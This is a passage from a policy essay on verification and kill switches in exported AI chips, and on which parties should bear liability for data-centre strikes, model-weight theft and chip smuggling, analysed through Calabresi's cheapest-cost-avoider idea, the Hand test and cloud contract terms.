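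Clipper was also voluntary, and buyers who disliked it could choose another product. The Chip Security Act would apply to every covered chip sold abroad, and there are few other sources of accelerators for buyers who object to American tracking. The United States can therefore demand more before it loses customers, although the H20 dispute suggests that China, at least, is prepared to do without American accelerators.

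### What would reassure a buyer, and what it costs the exporting state

A buyer would gain most from control over updates. NVIDIA could design its chips to accept new firmware only if both the company and the buyer had signed it. NVIDIA would then need the buyer's signature to add a kill switch, and the buyer would need NVIDIA's to remove the location check. The exporting state could no longer tighten its checks on chips already sold, because a smuggler who obtained the buyer's key could refuse every update. Urgent security fixes would also take longer.

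A buyer who could sign firmware without anyone else's approval would be even safer from foreign control, but could also remove the location check. The exporting state would notice because the altered firmware would fail attestation, but it would learn only that the chip had stopped returning valid responses.

The exporting state gives up much less by publishing the code. A ping's security does not depend on secret code, so a smuggler gains little from reading the program. NVIDIA has released the Fleet Intelligence agent as open source so that customers can audit it. But the agent runs on the host, and the worry about kill switches is about the firmware inside the accelerator. If NVIDIA also published that firmware and the tools to build it, a buyer could check that the published code matched the chip's attestation report. NVIDIA would probably resist, because it would be giving up trade secrets.

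An outside laboratory could instead read the firmware under a confidentiality agreement and look for an expiry date or a stop command, though it could not rule out a hidden circuit. It would have to examine every update, and a careful buyer would wait for it to finish before installing one. The exporting state would have to accept some delay and the risk that a laboratory in an unfriendly country finds flaws and passes them to smugglers.

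Some buyers may prefer verification that doesn't rely on software. On-site audits, which the bill accepts in place of pings, would suit a data centre with no internet connection, provided it admits inspectors. The June text accepts companies' own declarations mainly from those with headquarters in the United States and their subsidiaries. Other companies can use declarations only if the Secretary judges them reliable. A European operator that wants to be independent of Washington would therefore have fewer options than an American operator in the same country.

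Audits would also be hard to scale. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Those employees would write regulations, process licences and prepare reports, so somebody else would have to pay for large numbers of inspectors.

The easiest way to reassure buyers would be to turn the clause on kill switches into an actual ban. Congress could repeal it later, but until then a buyer could at least challenge an order to disable its chips as unlawful. The drawback for the exporting state is that it could find smuggled chips but not disable them. If a location check led investigators to 1,000 accelerators in Shenzhen, the United States could prosecute the reseller and NVIDIA could refuse to support the machines, but they would keep running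 until they broke.

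## Who can prevent each kind of harm, and at what cost

Once smuggled chips are running in Shenzhen, nobody outside China can do much about them, so it matters who could have stopped them earlier. Stolen weights and destroyed data centres are also hard to remedy afterwards. The six views identify different parties who could prevent these harms, and most of those parties can name someone else who might have done so at lower cost. Lawyers and economists have studied such disputes for decades, mostly in cases of ordinary accidents.

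### The cheapest cost avoider and the Hand test

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should try to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions. This usually means making the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider", pay for it. In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, Coleman calls the book the most important in fifty years on the theory of tort, the law of compensation for harm.

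When it is unclear who the cheapest cost avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, suggest charging whoever can most easily persuade that party to act. A hospital could hardly find out whether the firmware company, the server maker or the cloud provider was best able to prevent an attack on a management controller. A cloud provider that had to pay for the outage would have a reason to find out, and it buys enough servers to demand better firmware. Calabresi and Melamed add that a society may care about who ends up richer or poorer as well as about efficiency.

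A court may also have to decide whether a particular party took enough care. Hand (1947) gives a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In that case, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. The barge hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have called nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat.

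Hand wrote that an owner should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L

The barge's owner had failed this test, so it could recover only two-thirds of the damage from the sinking. A court could similarly divide the hospital's loss between the firmware company and the cloud provider.

The formula also implies that stricter rules make sense where more is at stake. Beykou, in a commentary for RUSI, similarly recommends voluntary standards for low-risk uses of AI and, for defence and critical infrastructure, requirements that extend further up the supply chain.

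### Why nobody fixes a flaw that is worth fixing

In an invented one-year example, a firmware flaw has a 2% chance of causing a $3 billion loss, split equally among 50 operators. The expected loss is $60 million. The maker can fix the flaw for $20 million, or each operator can protect its own servers for $2 million, which is $100 million in total.

The maker is the cheapest cost avoider. It fails the Hand test if it does nothing, because prevention would cost it $20 million, which is less than the expected loss of $60 million. An operator's share of that loss is only $1.2 million, so it has no reason to spend $2 million on prevention. The table shows what each party would do if it considered only its own costs.

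| Who decides | Cost of acting | Expected loss it avoids for itself | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker with no liability | $20 million | $0 | No |
| One of the 50 operators | $2 million | $1.2 million | No |
| Maker whose contracts cap its total liability at $500 million | $20 million | $10 million | No |
| Maker liable for the whole loss | $20 million | $60 million | Yes |
| One large operator that bears 40% of the loss and pays for the maker's fix | $20 million | $24 million | Yes |

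The maker would act if it were liable for just over $1 billion, which is a third of the loss. EU product liability law covers mainly harm to individuals, so that law alone would make the maker act only if patients and other private people suffered at least a third of the loss.

The operators could instead each pay the maker $400,000 and save $800,000. But an operator that refused to contribute would still get the fix and save the full $1.2 million, so each has a reason to leave the payment to the others. Calabresi and Melamed count the cost of excluding such freeloaders among the costs of bargaining. A very large operator can avoid the problem by paying alone, which may be one reason Google and Microsoft have put so much work into other companies' firmware.

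Nobody knows the probability of such an attack, but the Hand test doesn't require an exact figure. In this example, the maker should act if the yearly chance is above about 0.7%. If the maker does nothing, the operators' own protection is worth the money only if that chance is above 3.3%.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's *Least-Cost Avoidance* shows that if either of two parties could prevent an accident but they cannot tell which would do it more cheaply, both take too little care. Each pays the full cost of its own care but shares the benefit, because that care makes a claim against either party less likely. AI suppliers are often in this position, since Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre found that many organisations cannot see their whole supply chain. This is a good argument for laws that assign duties in advance, as the Cyber Resilience Act does, because a court ruling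 years later on who could have prevented the harm most cheaply gives the parties little guidance beforehand.

### When protection depends on the weakest or the strongest party

One good firmware fix protects everyone, but some protections work only if every party does its part. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models how self-interested parties behave when protection depends on the least effort any of them makes, the greatest effort, or their combined effort.

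An AI developer's weights are only as safe as the least secure data centre that holds a copy. In Varian's model, a data centre gains nothing from being more secure than the least secure one, so the one that gets the least benefit for its money sets the level of security for all. If their costs differ, adding more data centres makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include one where security is expensive. This supports the advice to keep the most valuable models in a few buildings.

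In this weakest-link case, making one party pay for every theft would not work. If the developer always compensated the data centres, the data centres would have no reason to be careful. Varian concludes that a court should set a standard of care for everyone and make only those who fall below it pay. For model weights, a regulator could require every data centre that holds a copy to meet one of RAND's security levels.

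Sometimes only the strongest effort counts. The hospital, for instance, needs one backup that works, and two poor ones can't replace it. In other cases the total effort matters, as when several companies search the same open firmware for flaws. In both cases, the model predicts that the party with the most to gain relative to its costs will do all the work while the others do nothing. That party may not be the one with the lowest costs. For example, a cloud provider with a lot to lose might build elaborate defences around a faulty controller that the firmware company could have repaired for less. Varian's remedy is to make the party with the lowest costs, here the firmware company, pay for everyone's losses.

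In the model, identical users of an open design put the same total effort into its security however many of them there are, although the ideal amount grows with their number. A published root of trust with 100 corporate users may therefore get no more scrutiny than one with ten. This is probably too pessimistic, since real companies sometimes share security work for reasons that aren't purely selfish, but wide adoption is still weak evidence that anyone has checked a design.

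### Why a military strike is different

Now suppose that the 2% chance of a $3 billion loss comes from drones, which could destroy a data centre that 50 customers use. No maker can remove this danger with a $20 million fix. Air defence for the site might cost $200 million a year (another invented figure), far more than the expected loss. Private companies are also generally not allowed to run their own air defences.

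The customers can still reduce the damage by keeping a copy in a distant region. If the copy costs each customer $300,000 a year and would prevent two-thirds of its loss, an expected $800,000, the customer has a reason to keep one even if no law makes anyone liable. Making the cloud provider pay for the strike might compensate the customers, but it would prevent little of the damage. If the law forbids customers to keep data abroad, the government may be the cheapest cost avoider, because it can change the rule.

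Unlike a firmware flaw, an attacker can also adapt to precautions. Varian models a contest between one attacker and one defender. If effort costs the defender less than the attacker, relative to what each stands to gain, the defender does just enough to make the attacker give up. If effort costs the attacker less, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacks continue. A cloud company that faces a state with cheap drones is probably in the second position. Its government can help by threatening to retaliate, or by defending a whole city, which costs much less per building.

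Hand's formula still applies to the customers' own precautions. He noted that the probability of harm, P, varies with place and time, so a barge is more dangerous when a storm threatens. Since the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, a customer that chooses to keep the only copy of its data there has had a much weaker excuse.

### How contracts and insurance divide losses now

Cloud contracts leave most of the loss with the customer. AWS's customer agreement of June 2026 excludes liability for lost profits and the value of customers' data, and for downtime it offers only "service credits", which are discounts on later bills. It caps AWS's total liability at what the customer paid for the affected service in the previous 12 months. An operator that paid $10 million in that period and suffered its full $60 million share of the loss in the firmware example could recover at most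 a sixth of that share, and only if the agreement covered that type of loss.

AWS and its customers are excused from duties that war prevents them from performing, except for payments they owe. Customers must also protect AWS against many claims by outsiders, so if a patient sued AWS over a model that a medical software company ran there, the company might have to pay AWS's costs. For customers in the EU, the limits on liability do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

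The May 2022 version of AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* sets out credits for customers whose servers run in at least two availability zones. If downtime exceeds about four minutes in a 30-day month, customers get a credit of 10% of that month's bill for computing in the affected region, rising to 30% after 7.2 hours and 100% after 36 hours. They must apply for the credit, and AWS owes nothing if the cause was beyond its reasonable control. Under the agreement, a server is unavailable only if it has lost its outside connection, so one that gives wrong answers because of a defective chip still counts as available. Bloomberg Law's *After a Cloud Outage, Contracts (and Facts) Matter* (2021) described credits as the industry's standard and only remedy for downtime.

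Chipmakers also limit their liability. NVIDIA promises repair or replacement under its warranties for GeForce graphics cards and the DGX Spark, a small AI computer, and caps its liability at the price paid. The warranties do not cover lost data or software, and using either product in a large data centre voids them. NVIDIA limits its liability for its larger DGX systems in the terms of sale.

Insurance can fill some of these gaps, but property and cyber policies usually exclude war. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attributed to Russia's military, disabled computers at the drug company Merck. Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion, but several of its property insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded hostile or warlike action. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to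 this attack. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

Insurers have since tightened their wording. Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, required stand-alone cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023 to exclude war and state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. If the hospital had such a policy, its insurer would probably pay after a criminal overwrote the server's firmware, or after state hackers attacked that hospital alone. It might refuse if the same hackers used the same flaw to stop hospitals across the country. The largest cyberattacks are therefore the hardest to insure against. Businesses can buy separate cover for war damage, but it will probably cost much more in a region that has just come under attack.

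### Whom the six views hold responsible for three incidents

The tables below apply the six views to three hypothetical incidents. A cross marks a party that cannot currently prevent or reduce the harm.

In the first incident, drones destroy a European data centre that runs the hospital's scan-sorting model.

| View | Party responsible | What it could have done | Law that reaches it now |
|---|---|---|---|
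| Operators | Cloud provider and hospital | Keep a tested copy elsewhere and enough radiologists to take over | NIS2 |
| Manufacturers | Server and chip makers | ✗ Nothing | None, as the products had no defect |
| AI developers | The model's developer | Have a second copy ready in another data centre | Its contract; the AI Act's duty concerns cybersecurity |
| Exporting state | United States | Approve replacement chips quickly | Export law gives it this power but no duty to the hospital |
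| National independence | The hospital's government | Provide air defence, spare chips and shared capacity abroad | Probably none that the hospital could enforce |
| Hardware open to checking | States that share a design | ✗ Nothing | None |

The law works fairly well for keeping the service running, because NIS2 places that duty on the two parties that can do it most cheaply. It does not settle who pays for damage to the building. The provider's insurer may refuse to pay, and the provider cannot realistically sue the attacking state. A government that wants data centres in exposed places may have to share the risk, as Britain and the United States do with terrorism insurance.

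In the second incident, a technician at the data centre uses a device like the one in the TEE.fail attack to forge an attestation, then copies the developer's weights and the hospital's scans.

| View | Party responsible | What it could have done | Law that reaches it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Cloud provider | Make technicians work in pairs and record who opens each server | NIS2; data protection law for the scans; a contract that may cap damages |
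| Manufacturers | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA | Improve memory encryption in future processors; warn customers about current ones | Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027; product liability does not cover stolen weights |
| AI developers | The model's developer | Keep the weights in a few buildings with vetted staff | AI Act, if the model poses systemic risk |
| Exporting state | United States | ✗ Nothing, as a location check would show the server in the right place | None |
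| National independence | The hospital's government | Require a domestic operator, which limits foreign orders but not dishonest staff | None yet; the Cloud and AI Development Act is only a proposal |
| Hardware open to checking | States that share a design | Require seals and cameras, as an open design would not stop the device | None, as no treaty exists |

Guarding the data centre is the only defence for servers already in use, so the cloud provider is probably the cheapest cost avoider. Even if better encryption proved cheaper in the long run, Calabresi and Melamed's fallback rule would still favour putting the cost on the provider, because it can press Intel and AMD for improvements.

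The standard contract largely defeats this by excluding the value of the customer's data, which would probably include the weights. In the EU, a developer could argue that the technician's theft was wilful misconduct by the provider, but a court might attribute the misconduct to the technician alone.

In the third incident, a company in Malaysia buys a rack of 72 NVIDIA accelerators and secretly resells it to a Chinese firm that US law bars from receiving it.

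| View | Party responsible | What it could have done | Law that reaches it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | The Malaysian company | Keep the rack where it had promised | US export law, which is hard to enforce abroad |
| Manufacturers | NVIDIA and the server maker | Investigate the buyer and require location reports | US export law, if they knew or had reason to know; the Chip Security Act is only a bill |
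| AI developers | Any developer | ✗ Nothing | None |
| Exporting state | US Commerce Department | Run location checks and send inspectors | Export law gives it the power, but nobody can claim compensation for a missed rack |
| National independence | Malaysia | Inspect re-exports | Its own trade law, which has required permits for exporting American AI chips since July 2025 |
| Hardware open to checking | States in a future treaty | ✗ Nothing until they have agreed on one | None |

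Preventing this harm would cost the smuggler only its profit, so the law has to deter smuggling or rely on someone else to prevent it. Malaysia can inspect shipments, but it would pay for the inspections while the United States got most of the benefit. China's government might not regard the resale as a harm.

NVIDIA is in much the same position as the maker with no liability in the firmware example, because it can add location checks more cheaply than anyone else but does not bear the harm. That supports a legal duty, although the Hand test cannot determine how strict the duty should be. The loss that worries the US government is a rival state's gain in computing power, rather than the price of the rack's accelerators, which would be worth about $2.7 million at the price in the Russian smuggling case. A court has no good way to put a dollar value on that gain, as it could with a hospital's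 lost income, so Congress has to make that judgement.
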